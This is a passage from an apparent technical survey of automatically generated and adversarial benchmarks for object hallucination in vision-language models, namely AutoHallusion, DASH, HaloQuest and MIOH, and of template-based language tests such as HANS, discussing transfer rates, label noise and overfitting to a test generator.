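The other models, except Claude 3, did better on GPT-4V-Turbo's images than on their own. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the models' expectations, since an object that is unexpected for one model may be less so for another. The drop in the attack's success rate was much smaller or absent for images made by removing an object, where the overall rate rose by one or two points for all four other models.

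Comparing models with such a generator can be misleading. GPT-4V-Turbo looked far more reliable than miniGPT4 when each was tested on its own images, but the two were level on the common images. The second comparison is also unfair, but to GPT-4V-Turbo, because only that model had to answer questions about objects it had proposed itself. A fairer common set would draw equally on the proposals of all the models, or on those of a model that is not being tested.

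The images common to both models also give a rough transfer rate. Of 200 abnormal-insertion cases, 192 caused at least one error in GPT-4V-Turbo and 179 did so in Gemini Pro Vision. At least 171 cases must have caused errors in both, so between 89% and 93% of the cases that GPT-4V-Turbo failed also transferred to Gemini Pro Vision. But when almost every case causes an error in every model, a high transfer rate is unavoidable and is little evidence of shared weaknesses. Wrong answers about existence would be a better basis, but the published totals allow a transfer rate anywhere from 46% to 100%.

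### Pasted objects and real photographs

AutoHallusion's inserted objects look pasted because the program cuts each object out of a picture and places it on top of the scene. Wu and colleagues preferred this to blending the object in with a generative model, since pasting guarantees that the object is there. They list the visible traces of editing as a limitation. The models often detected these traces. GPT-4V, for example, described a giraffe in a kitchen as an edited-in image rather than an actual giraffe. Pasted objects can also be hard to make out. Wu and colleagues list a refrigerator on a mountain trail, which people could not recognise either, among the program's failures.

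A later benchmark, *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems. It replaced objects in COCO photographs with others that rarely appear in such scenes. In one image, a bear replaces a skier but the skis remain. A generative model blended each new object into the picture, and people discarded poor images, which left 1,387 edited images based on 757 originals. Asked a single question about whether the new object was there, nine models missed it between 6.8% and 29.3% of the time. GPT-4o missed it 12.4% of the time.

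These rates are far below AutoHallusion's, but the two tests differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap is due to the pasting. Xu and colleagues used newer models, better-looking images and a stricter selection, and they did not count a case as a failure just because one of several answers was wrong.

Their design does allow a more direct estimate of the effect of context. When they asked about an object that stayed in the picture, such as the skis, accuracy was 1.8 to 8.1 points lower after the swap than before. The editing itself may have caused some of that drop, since the generative model can also alter nearby objects. If the estimate is about right, an unusual context causes errors in ordinary-looking photographs, but far fewer than you would expect from a 98.7% success rate.

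*HaloQuest*, by Wang, Bingham and colleagues, addresses a separate question, whether generated images can stand in for real ones. It compared the two using 608 test questions, 391 about generated images and 217 about photographs. Some questions contain a false premise, such as asking for the colour of a flag that is not there. Others ask about something the image does not show, or about a detail that is hard to see. Across models, accuracy on the generated images correlated very closely with accuracy on the photographs (r = 0.97).

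A correlation that high is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong, as they did here. Human raters accepted 6.0% of the weakest model's answers about photographs and 78.7% of the strongest model's. But the published scores still give a correlation of about 0.92 for the 13 open models alone, so the high correlation is not due only to the lead of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The absolute scores matched less well. BEiT-3, the best of the open models, answered 41.2% of the questions about generated images correctly and 26.3% of those about photographs.

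HaloQuest is therefore good evidence that models can rank in much the same order on generated images as on photographs. It is weaker evidence that this holds for AutoHallusion's images. HaloQuest took its generated images from online galleries of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion work, and its annotators kept only those that were coherent and free of artefacts, a test many of AutoHallusion's images would have failed.

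### Training on the generated images

Wu and colleagues warned about fine-tuning on small benchmarks, but they did not fine-tune a model on AutoHallusion's output, so there is no direct evidence on whether the generator solves the problem that partly motivated it. DASH, a later system, did include fine-tuning on its own output.

AutoHallusion probably reduces item overfitting, since the program can keep making new scenes with new objects. But the curated benchmark is a fixed list like any other once developers can download it, and Wu and colleagues did not examine what happens to its scores after that.

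Generator overfitting is the greater risk, because all the images come from three strategies and the questions concern only existence and position. A model trained on these images might learn to look for the sharp outline of a pasted object and answer yes whenever the object matched the name in the question. It might also learn to answer no when asked about the missing one of two objects that usually appear together. Both habits would raise its score on new AutoHallusion items but help little with ordinary photographs. A useful experiment would be to train a model on the two insertion strategies, then test it on the removal strategy and on unedited photographs.

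Wang and colleagues did something similar with HaloQuest, although people wrote or checked much of that data. They trained four models on a mixture of HaloQuest's training examples and a general set of questions about images. All four scored 16 to 23 points higher on HaloQuest's test questions than when trained on the general set alone, and none got worse on the general test. The team also tested two of the models on POPE, a hallucination benchmark of yes/no questions about which objects are in a photograph.

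| mPLUG-Owl, accuracy | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloQuest test questions | 9.7 | 25.8 | 16.1 |
| POPE, random absent objects | 50 | 64 | 14 |
| POPE, popular absent objects | 54 | 62 | 8 |
| POPE, adversarial absent objects | 51 | 57 | 6 |

The gain was smallest on the adversarial questions, which ask about objects that often occur together with those in the picture and so test the weakness that AutoHallusion targets. The average gain on POPE was about 9 points, which differs from the gain on HaloQuest by about 7 points. This difference doesn't precisely measure generator overfitting, because guessing yields 50% on POPE and much less on HaloQuest's open questions. But the gain on POPE does show that training on a hallucination dataset can improve results on photographs and questions from another source.

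### Results for newer models

The AutoHallusion paper covers models from 2023 and early 2024. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, by Min, Kim and colleagues, tests more recent models on a related problem. Its benchmark, MIOH, has 3,484 questions about the existence, number, attributes and position of objects in sets of photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 63.1%, while the average for all 29 models was 36.1%.

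MIOH uses a version of AutoHallusion's idea that doesn't require editing images. Min and colleagues counted how often objects appear together in COCO, then looked for photographs that lack an object but contain the things usually found with it, such as a kitchen without a frying pan. They also used an image-matching model to find photographs that resemble the description of an object they don't contain. They call questions about either kind of photograph "hard negatives".

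| Model | Existence, easy (%) | Existence, hard negative (%) | Position, easy (%) | Position, hard negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.4 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 66.4 |
| Average of all models | 62.4 | 51.9 | 46.9 | 35.2 |

Misleading context lowered GPT-5's score on existence questions by less than three points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by less than two, compared with more than ten for the average model. Both models' scores dropped much more on questions about position. They also did far worse when they had to search more photographs at once, with GPT-5's accuracy on existence questions falling to 55.3%. So by 2025, the best models rarely reported an object just because the things usually found with it were there, at least in unedited photographs. MIOH never adds anything to a picture, so it doesn't test whether they would also notice a small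 sheep pasted into an office.

Researchers who work on reducing hallucinations still use hand-made tests. *DreamRealm* (2026) reports results on six benchmarks of visual perception and hallucination, including HallusionBench but not AutoHallusion. However, one paper's choice of tests is weak evidence about the field.

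## DASH: finding clusters of real images that cause the same error

DASH searches a huge collection of web images for groups of similar pictures in which a vision-language model falsely detects the same object. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, called such a group a systematic hallucination. Repeating the same wrong answer on fifty similar pictures is a failure pattern, while a single wrong answer may be an accident. DASH uses the web images unedited, so editing cannot have caused the errors, as it might have in AutoHallusion.

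Augustin and colleagues looked for one kind of error, in which a model answers "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" although the image contains no leopard. They tested PaliGemma, a small model from Google, and two versions of the open model LLaVA-NeXT, one built on the language model Vicuna and the other on Mistral. They used 380 object names from four image collections, 80 from COCO and 100 each from ImageNet, Objects365 and OpenImages.

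### From a query to a cluster

For each object, the language model Llama 3.1-70B writes 50 descriptions of scenes. DASH instructs it to describe things that often appear near the object, without mentioning the object or any of its parts. For "hummingbird", a suitable description is a garden full of red flowers. The simpler version of DASH uses these descriptions as search queries.

Llama knows nothing about the model under test, so its guesses may miss that model's particular weaknesses. The second version therefore turns each description into an image and adjusts the image to mislead the model. It minimises the sum of two losses:

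L_vlm = −log p("yes" | image, question)

L_det = −log(1 − p_det)

The first loss is small when the vision-language model is likely to answer "yes". In the second, p_det is how confident an object detector, OWLv2, is that the object is in the image, so the loss is small when the detector doesn't find the object. Without the second loss, the program could succeed by drawing the object.

In one case the object was a pill bottle and the description mentioned slippers next to furniture. LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna initially gave "yes" a probability of 0.21, so the first loss was −log 0.21 = 1.56. Optimisation raised the probability to 0.87 and cut this loss to 0.14, while the detector's confidence stayed at zero. If the program had drawn a pill bottle and the detector had been 90% confident, the second loss would have risen to 2.30 and outweighed the drop in the first.

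The program does not change pixels directly, because that tends to produce patterns that fool a model without showing anything recognisable. It changes the inputs of an image generator instead, namely the encoded description and the random noise from which the generator starts. The finished image is only a query. The rest of the search uses existing images:

1. For each of the 50 queries, the program retrieves the 20 most similar images from ReLAION-5B, a public collection of several billion web images with captions. It measures similarity with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as comparable lists of numbers.
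2. It discards every image in which the detector's confidence exceeds 0.1, then every image for which the vision-language model answers "no".
3. For each remaining image, it retrieves 50 similar ones, leaves out near-duplicates and applies the same two filters.
4. It merges groups of images that look alike into clusters.

The third step checks whether an error is isolated or part of a pattern. PaliGemma wrongly answered "yes" to about 2% of the questions about absent objects in POPE, the yes/no benchmark based on COCO photographs. If its errors were that rare everywhere and independent of each other, 50 similar images would contain about one more error, but the clusters contain far more than that.

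| Model searched | Clusters, text queries | Clusters, image queries | Images, text queries | Images, image queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 1,892 | 3,895 | 99,300 | 221,700 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 3,632 | 4,632 | 162,400 | 252,000 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 2,001 | 3,229 | 78,500 | 133,800 |

The table adds up to more than 19,000 clusters and about 948,000 images, which Augustin and colleagues round to 950,000. The image total may count an image more than once if it misled two models or if both kinds of query found it.

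Text queries mostly led to errors that a person might predict, such as LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna reporting dams in pictures of waterfalls. Image queries found those too, but also found clusters of cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet in which the model reported a dam. PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads, apples in pictures of colourful wellington boots and sausages in pictures of baobab trees. Augustin and colleagues could only guess at the causes. They note that some beads have a leopard pattern, although those in the cluster do not.

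Rare objects produced the most errors. For the least common objects in OpenImages, the program found an average of 506 images per object that misled PaliGemma.

DASH keeps only the images that misled the model, so a cluster's size doesn't show how often the model makes the same error on similar images. If a cluster contains 50 pictures of beads, PaliGemma might wrongly detect a leopard in most pictures of beads or in only a small minority of them.

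### Checking the labels

No person checks the images during the search, so the results depend on the detector's accuracy. To measure it, Augustin and colleagues examined ten images from the image-query search on PaliGemma for each of the 380 objects. They found the object in 5.2% of the images and judged another 7.8% ambiguous, such as an aerial view in which a house might be a barn.

They then applied the same check to POPE. PaliGemma had answered "yes" to 137 of the 4,500 questions for which POPE's answer was "no". Of these 137 apparent hallucinations, 71 were clear errors, 31 (22.6%) were ambiguous, and in 35 (25.5%) the object was in the photograph.

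These percentages apply only to the disputed items. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled the whole benchmark and found that 1.7% of its 4,500 "no" answers were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. That is about 77 wrong answers, roughly as many as PaliGemma's clear errors. When a model makes few real mistakes, wrong labels account for a large share of its apparent ones. They also affected the results of *SpecLook* (2026), a method for choosing where in an image a model should look. Of 234 answers that POPE marked as wrong, 59% were right under the corrected labels and another 18% were removed as ambiguous.

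POPE's "yes" answers were worse, with 9.3% wrong and 13.8% ambiguous. For example, the COCO annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle. Such mistakes raise the scores of models that readily answer "yes", and correcting them changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" 54% of the time, fell from first to tenth, while InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" 44% of the time, rose from twelfth to second.

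DASH's labels are therefore cleaner than POPE's where a model and the label disagree, but the remaining mistakes are concentrated in a few objects, and most objects had none in the check. The detector, OWLv2, did not count vans as cars and missed mountain bikes that were small in the picture. If the detector repeatedly misses the same thing and the vision-language model correctly reports it, DASH will produce a cluster of apparent hallucinations. Some of the 19,000 clusters are probably caused by detector errors like these.

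### Do the same images mislead other models?

Augustin and colleagues showed the images they found for each model to the other two models and to seven more. The table gives each model's transfer rate, averaged over the searches, and its share of correct answers on ordinary images that do contain the object.

| Model | Average transfer rate (%) | Correct when the object is present (%) |
|---|---|---|
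| Prismatic with CLIP | 60 | 83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 56 | 87 |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | 43 | 77 |
| PaliGemma | 35 | 81 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 31 | 83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama | 31 | 81 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19 | 85 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 18 | 85 |
| Llama 3.2-VL | 11 | 80 |

PaliGemma's 35% is more than ten times its 3% rate of disputed answers on POPE, even though the images came from searches on other models. Many of the patterns evidently occur in more than one model.

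In these comparisons, a model's components mattered more than its size. The two Prismatic models share a language model, but one processes images with CLIP and the other with SigLIP, and the SigLIP version's transfer rate is 17 points lower. The SigLIP version also recognises fewer objects that are present, so part of its advantage is a general tendency to answer "no". Qwen2-VL-72B's language component has about ten times as many parameters as Qwen2-VL-7B's, but the two models did almost equally well.

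Label noise makes the lowest rates hard to interpret. Llama 3.2-VL answered "yes" to 10% of the images from the image-query search on PaliGemma, but 13% of the checked images in that set contained the object or were ambiguous, so many of its "yes" answers could be correct or defensible. DASH-B, a smaller benchmark in which people checked every image, provides better evidence that strong models share some of these weaknesses.

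### Do the errors survive a change of wording?

To test whether the errors depended on the exact wording of the question, Augustin and colleagues asked each of the three original models about its own images in 11 other ways, such as "Does this image contain a leopard?" LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna still answered "yes" 82.3% of the time on average and LLaVA-NeXT Mistral 78.9%, and the rates varied only moderately between wordings.

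PaliGemma averaged 71.6%, but its rate varied much more with the wording of the question. It answered "yes" to about 87% of the images when asked "Does this image have a …?" and to only 31% when asked "Is … in the image?" Google had trained PaliGemma on OpenImages with almost exactly the second question. That training apparently made the model less likely to answer "yes" wrongly, but the improvement was largely limited to that wording.

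This resembles generator overfitting, because an evaluator who used only the training wording would miss most of the errors. But the comparison included only images without the object, so the results would look the same if PaliGemma answered "no" more often to that wording regardless of the image.

### Tests made from a model's own errors

DASH-B is a fixed benchmark made from the program's output. Augustin and colleagues pooled the images from all the searches and kept those that also misled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people then checked the images for 70 objects, which left 1,341 images without the object. The researchers added about as many Flickr photographs that clearly show the object, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 50%.

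| Model | Part in the search | POPE accuracy (%) | DASH-B accuracy (%) | DASH-B, correct when the object is absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | searched | 87.6 | 53.7 | 10.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | searched | 88.0 | 61.7 | 30.1 |
| PaliGemma | searched | 87.2 | 62.0 | 26.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama | none | 88.0 | 65.2 | 37.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | none | 88.7 | 75.1 | 60.2 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | none | 90.6 | 77.5 | 57.3 |
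| GPT-4o-mini | none | 84.2 | 86.3 | 77.0 |

The first three scores can't be compared fairly with the others, because the program picked images that those models got wrong, which lowered their scores. Augustin and colleagues warn about this bias. They give no DASH-B scores for Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL, because the benchmark's design guarantees that both models fail on every picture without the object.

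The effect can be large. Suppose models A and B each err on 1,000 of 10,000 images, and their errors are independent. On a test built from A's 1,000 errors, A would score 0% and B about 90%, although they are equally accurate overall. If B is closely related to A and shares half of its errors, B would score 50%. On a test built from the errors of an unrelated model C, A and B would both score about 90%.

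The images found for PaliGemma allow a fair comparison of the versions of LLaVA-NeXT. Of the images found with image queries, Vicuna answered "yes" to 43%, Mistral to 23% and Llama to 22%. Vicuna is clearly more prone to these errors than Mistral and Llama, which are about level. Mistral's seven-point deficit on absent objects in DASH-B may therefore be largely due to how the benchmark's images were selected.

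Researchers had already argued about this problem in language tests. Around 2020, several groups began building tests by having people write questions until a chosen model (the adversary) answered wrongly, or by removing questions that were easy for it. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that finding items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can top the ranking by making different errors from the adversary's, even if it makes just as many. The test also stops covering whatever the adversary does well.

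Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with 18 adversary models. They filtered four existing tests by algorithmically removing items that simple classifiers could solve using an adversary's internal representation of the text. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary, and nearly every model fell several places when it served as its own adversary.

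Phang and colleagues also found that stronger adversaries left more items on which human annotators had disagreed. Similarly, wrong labels in POPE are concentrated among a model's apparent errors. Selecting items that a model appears to get wrong also selects more items with wrong labels, so it matters that DASH-B was checked by hand.

*Dynabench* (2021), which presents a platform for collecting adversarial questions, responds to some of these objections. It suggests using several models as adversaries, so that the test depends less on the peculiarities of one, and adding ordinary data to cover average as well as worst cases. DASH-B partly follows the first suggestion, since its images were chosen using five models, but it does not follow the second, because all its images without the object misled a model.

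A more modest defence is that such tests find errors but don't estimate how common those errors are. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts that the tests help researchers understand a model's limits, but considers absolute scores on them meaningless as measures of ability. If a model makes any errors, someone can assemble a test on which it scores zero. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that including many adversarial examples may give rare events too much weight.

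PaliGemma wrongly answered "yes" to only about 2% of POPE's questions about absent objects, but did so for every image that DASH found for it. The 2% is an estimate of how often the model errs on COCO photographs with 80 kinds of object. The DASH images show where it errs outside that narrow range, but to estimate how often such errors will occur, a user needs a random sample of their own images.

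### Fine-tuning on the clusters

In a small experiment, Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on DASH's output, similar to what researchers who study language tests call inoculation by fine-tuning. For each object, they used 200 misleading images, for which the right answer was "no", and 400 images that contained the object. They excluded every DASH-B image from the training data, so DASH-B can serve as the fresh items for calculating generator overfitting.

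The table treats three other benchmarks as the independent test in turn. AMBER's existence questions resemble POPE's, while R-Bench concerns relations between objects.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Generator overfitting (points) | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-B | 56.4 | 68.0 | +11.6 | – | −27% |
| AMBER, existence | 93.2 | 95.4 | +2.2 | 9.4 | −32% |
| R-Bench | 79.9 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 11.3 | −1% |
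| POPE | 87.2 | 86.4 | −0.8 | 12.4 | +6% |

By this measure, most of the improvement on DASH-B did not carry over to other tests. But the point gains are not directly comparable, because PaliGemma started at 93.2% on AMBER and could gain at most 6.8 points there. The 2.2 points it gained removed a larger share of its errors than the 11.6 points it gained on DASH-B, so in relative terms AMBER shows no generator overfitting. PaliGemma's R-Bench score barely changed despite plenty of room for improvement, though R-Bench tests a somewhat different ability.

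Errors in POPE's labels may explain part of the fall on that benchmark. A model that learns to be more cautious about answering "yes" will lose points on the 9.3% of "yes" labels that are wrong. Scoring both versions of PaliGemma on the corrected labels would show how much of the fall is real.

PaliGemma's starting score on DASH-B is uncertain. Augustin and colleagues give it as 56.4% in the fine-tuning results but 62.0% in their comparison of models. Both figures include the same 26.4% for absent objects, but the score on images that contain the object is 86.4% in the fine-tuning results and 97.7% in the comparison. With the higher starting score, the gain on DASH-B is only 6.0 points, and generator overfitting drops to between 3.8 and 6.8 points. Fine-tuning would then have made the model worse at recognising objects that are present, rather than better. Its improvement on absent objects,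 from 26.4% to 45.9%, is the same either way.

DASH-B also differs somewhat from the training set, because it contains images that both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL answered incorrectly, while the training set contains images that both answered correctly. The clusters that Augustin and colleagues held back from training, one for each object, are a closer match. PaliGemma's accuracy on those clusters rose from 0% to 57.6%, so the model learned something that applied to groups of images it had not seen. But the 0% is a result of how the images were selected, and almost any change to the model would have raised it.

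An earlier version of the fine-tuned model scored 77.7% on the held-back clusters and 96.2% on AMBER, but it recognised only 56.6% of objects in ordinary Objects365 images, down from 69.0%, because it had partly learned to answer "no". When Augustin and colleagues replaced some of its training images with ones from Objects365, recognition rose to 73.0% and the gains on the hallucination tests shrank. Generator overfitting can therefore depend on the ordinary examples in the training mixture as well as on the generator.

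The experiment shows that a model can learn from the images DASH finds, and that some of the improvement can carry over to a test from another source. It used only one small model, and Augustin and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They did not train a second copy on ordinary images without the object, so the gains might come from practice at answering the question rather than from the misleading images.

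Research on language models gives some reason to be cautious about a single round of such training. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes an earlier comparison in which one round of adversarial examples improved accuracy only on adversarial tests. Phang and colleagues cite later work in which models did better after many rounds. With DASH, further rounds would mean finding new clusters of images that cause errors in the fine-tuned PaliGemma and training it again.

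## HANS and CheckList: language tests made from templates

Language researchers generated tests from templates several years before AutoHallusion and DASH. Two of these tests, HANS (2019) and CheckList (2020), showed that models that did well on ordinary benchmarks made errors on very simple sentences. Researchers also trained models on template items and measured how much of the improvement carried over to other sentences, so this older work provides some of the most detailed evidence on generator overfitting.

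### Three shortcuts in textual entailment

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. Researchers usually trained models for this task on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of 392,702 sentence pairs.

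McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI relied on three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis that uses only words from the premise.
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken string of its own words.
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it.

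The lexical overlap shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 MNLI training pairs and the wrong answer for 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut.

HANS has ten templates for each shortcut, five on which it gives the right answer and five on which it misleads. With 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates, the test contains 30,000 items. One of the misleading templates for the subsequence shortcut is:

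The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V

N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. One premise from this template is "The managers near the scientist resigned", with the hypothesis "The scientist resigned". The hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise, so the shortcut predicts entailment. But the premise says that the managers resigned, so the right answer is non-entailment. HANS uses this label for both contradiction and neutral because the difference was often unclear for such sentences.

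The table gives accuracy in percent for four models. BERT, a language model from Google, was among the best of its time.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Guessing would yield 50% on HANS. Where the shortcuts gave the right answer, the models scored between 93% and 100%.

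People also found the sentences harder than MNLI's. Three linguists averaged 97%, but 95 crowd workers averaged only 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues had excluded another 105 who failed simple control questions. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), whereas the models' errors were almost all on non-entailment, as the shortcuts would predict.

### A hundred copies of the same model

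The HANS scores were reported without any measure of how much they vary between training runs. To measure this variation, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

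All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. The next table shows their accuracy on HANS items where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

| HANS items | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all five templates | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Lexical overlap, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Lexical overlap, passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |
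| Subsequence, all five templates | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent, all five templates | 3 | 13 | 24 |

The first row is based on 5,000 items per copy, which keeps sampling error below one point, so the copies really did differ. The 2023 paper *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* reports that later researchers could divide the copies into two groups, one that used syntax with some success and one that treated sentences much like unordered bags of words. It adds that training had led the two groups to separate regions of low error.

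These results limit what a researcher can conclude from one trained model. Some copies of BERT nearly always accepted that "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor", while others usually rejected it, so that error depends on the training run. All 100 copies failed on passive sentences, so that failure can fairly be attributed to BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. Anyone measuring transfer rates should therefore check other copies of the same model before testing different models.

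BERT's scores are not always as stable as they are on MNLI, either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small test of paraphrases. After removing the noise due to the test set's limited size, it estimated a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger.

### Training on HANS-like items

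McCoy and colleagues also added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data. None of these items appeared in HANS. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Two of the simpler models got worse on MNLI; Decomposable Attention fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

A perfect score on fresh items could mean that BERT had learned some grammar or merely that it had learned 30 templates. In five further experiments, the researchers withheld six templates at a time from training, so that each template was withheld once. Averaging their published results for BERT gives:

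| HANS templates | Trained on MNLI only (%) | Template withheld (%) | All templates in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 on which a shortcut misleads | 12 | 56 | 100 |
| 15 on which a shortcut works | 98 | 73 | 100 |
| All 30 | 55 | 64 | 100 |

Overall accuracy rose by 45 points on templates that BERT had trained on, but by only 9 points on the others. These averages include both complete successes and complete failures. On sentences with subject and object swapped, BERT went from 0% to 100% without having trained on that template. On at least 12 of the 15 misleading templates, it scored higher than any of the 100 ordinary copies in the later experiment, so its scores are unlikely to be due to luck in training.

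BERT got all the withheld passive sentences wrong. When the only passives in its training data were labelled "entailment", it gave that label to every withheld passive, though the correct label was "non-entailment". When the training passives were all labelled "non-entailment", it made the opposite mistake. BERT had evidently learned to connect the passive form with a label instead of working out who did what.

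For an independent test, McCoy and colleagues used sentences by Dasgupta and colleagues that compare two things. A simplified example is whether "The cat is not nastier than the dog" entails "The dog is not nastier than the cat". HANS contains no such comparisons and uses different vocabulary.

| Non-entailment items | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Generator overfitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
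| HANS | 12 | 100 | 88 | – |
| Dasgupta and colleagues, short sentences | 28 | 73 | 45 | 43 |
| Dasgupta and colleagues, long sentences | 26 | 33 | 7 | 81 |

BERT still classified all the entailment items correctly, so it had not simply learned to predict "non-entailment" more often. About half of the gain on HANS carried over to the short sentences and hardly any to the long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that sentence length explains the difference, since most HANS sentences are short.

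### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail a challenge test because its training data lacked similar examples or because it cannot learn the skill. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed telling these causes apart by fine-tuning the model on a small number of challenge items, then measuring its accuracy on other items from both the original and the challenge test. They describe three possible outcomes.

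| Original score | Challenge score | Interpretation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Rises to about the original score | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has a weakness that a little more data does not fix | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| Falls | May rise or not | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains misleading cues | Numerical reasoning, Adversarial SQuAD |

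Most of these examples come from automatically generated variations on MNLI. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which does not change the right answer. After training on 100 of these items, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on MNLI and on the word-overlap test.

ESIM also needed only 100 examples to close the entire gap on numerical reasoning, but it became worse on MNLI. Liu and colleagues doubted that the model had learned arithmetic so quickly. They found that three simple rules could solve more than 80% of the generated test with very little numerical reasoning. In 35% of the items, the hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those items were labeled "neutral".

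Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test, had a similar flaw. Its generator always adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage, so a model can do well by ignoring the last sentence. After training on 400 examples, a model called BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on the original and adversarial tests, but its score on the original test dropped by 7%. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found the same trade-off in questions about tables, where training on 100 to 300 altered examples raised scores on altered items and lowered them on the original tests.

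The first outcome is ambiguous because the model is trained and tested on items from the same generator, so it may have learned to ignore only one particular phrase. Testing it with a different irrelevant phrase would help show whether it has. The second outcome is not ambiguous in this way, because a model that cannot improve even on fresh items has not overfitted the generator.

### Changing the sentences and the numbers

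Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, added the missing check by varying how the test items differed from the training items. They studied two kinds of inference:

- **Dative alternation:** "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him".
- **Numerical comparison:** a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2 years. It did not last less than 5 years, and it may or may not have lasted 8.

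The researchers turned 58 sentences from MNLI into templates by replacing at least four phrases in each with blanks. Crowd workers suggested ways to fill every blank, and a program combined their suggestions into about 91,000 dative items and 602,000 number items. The researchers also sorted the templates by length and grammatical complexity.

BERT fine-tuned only on MNLI scored 50.8% on the dative items and 39.8% on the number items. It was then trained on items from some templates and tested on items from others. After 4,000 dative examples, its accuracy on contradictions rose from almost zero to 90%. The number items required more training. BERT had apparently learned them after 10,000 examples and was nearly perfect after 100,000. By the reasoning of Liu and colleagues, the problem was that MNLI lacked such examples. However, BERT's MNLI score fell by about 2% after the dative training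 and by up to 6.5% after the number training.

In the controlled tests, however, BERT trained on simple dative sentences did well on other simple ones, but on complex ones it did worse than BERT trained on complex sentences. Changing the verb made little difference. For numbers, the grammar of the sentence hardly mattered, making a difference of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples. But when BERT trained on numbers from 30 to 49, its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299 stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have levelled off.

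Rozen and colleagues suspect that BERT memorised which number in each pair was larger. This is plausible, because the range from 30 to 49 allows only 400 ordered pairs, so each would occur about 50 times in 20,000 examples. An evaluator who wrote new sentences with the same numbers would have concluded that BERT could compare numbers. New test items are therefore a useful check only if they differ from the training items in the way that matters, which is hard to know in advance.

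### CheckList

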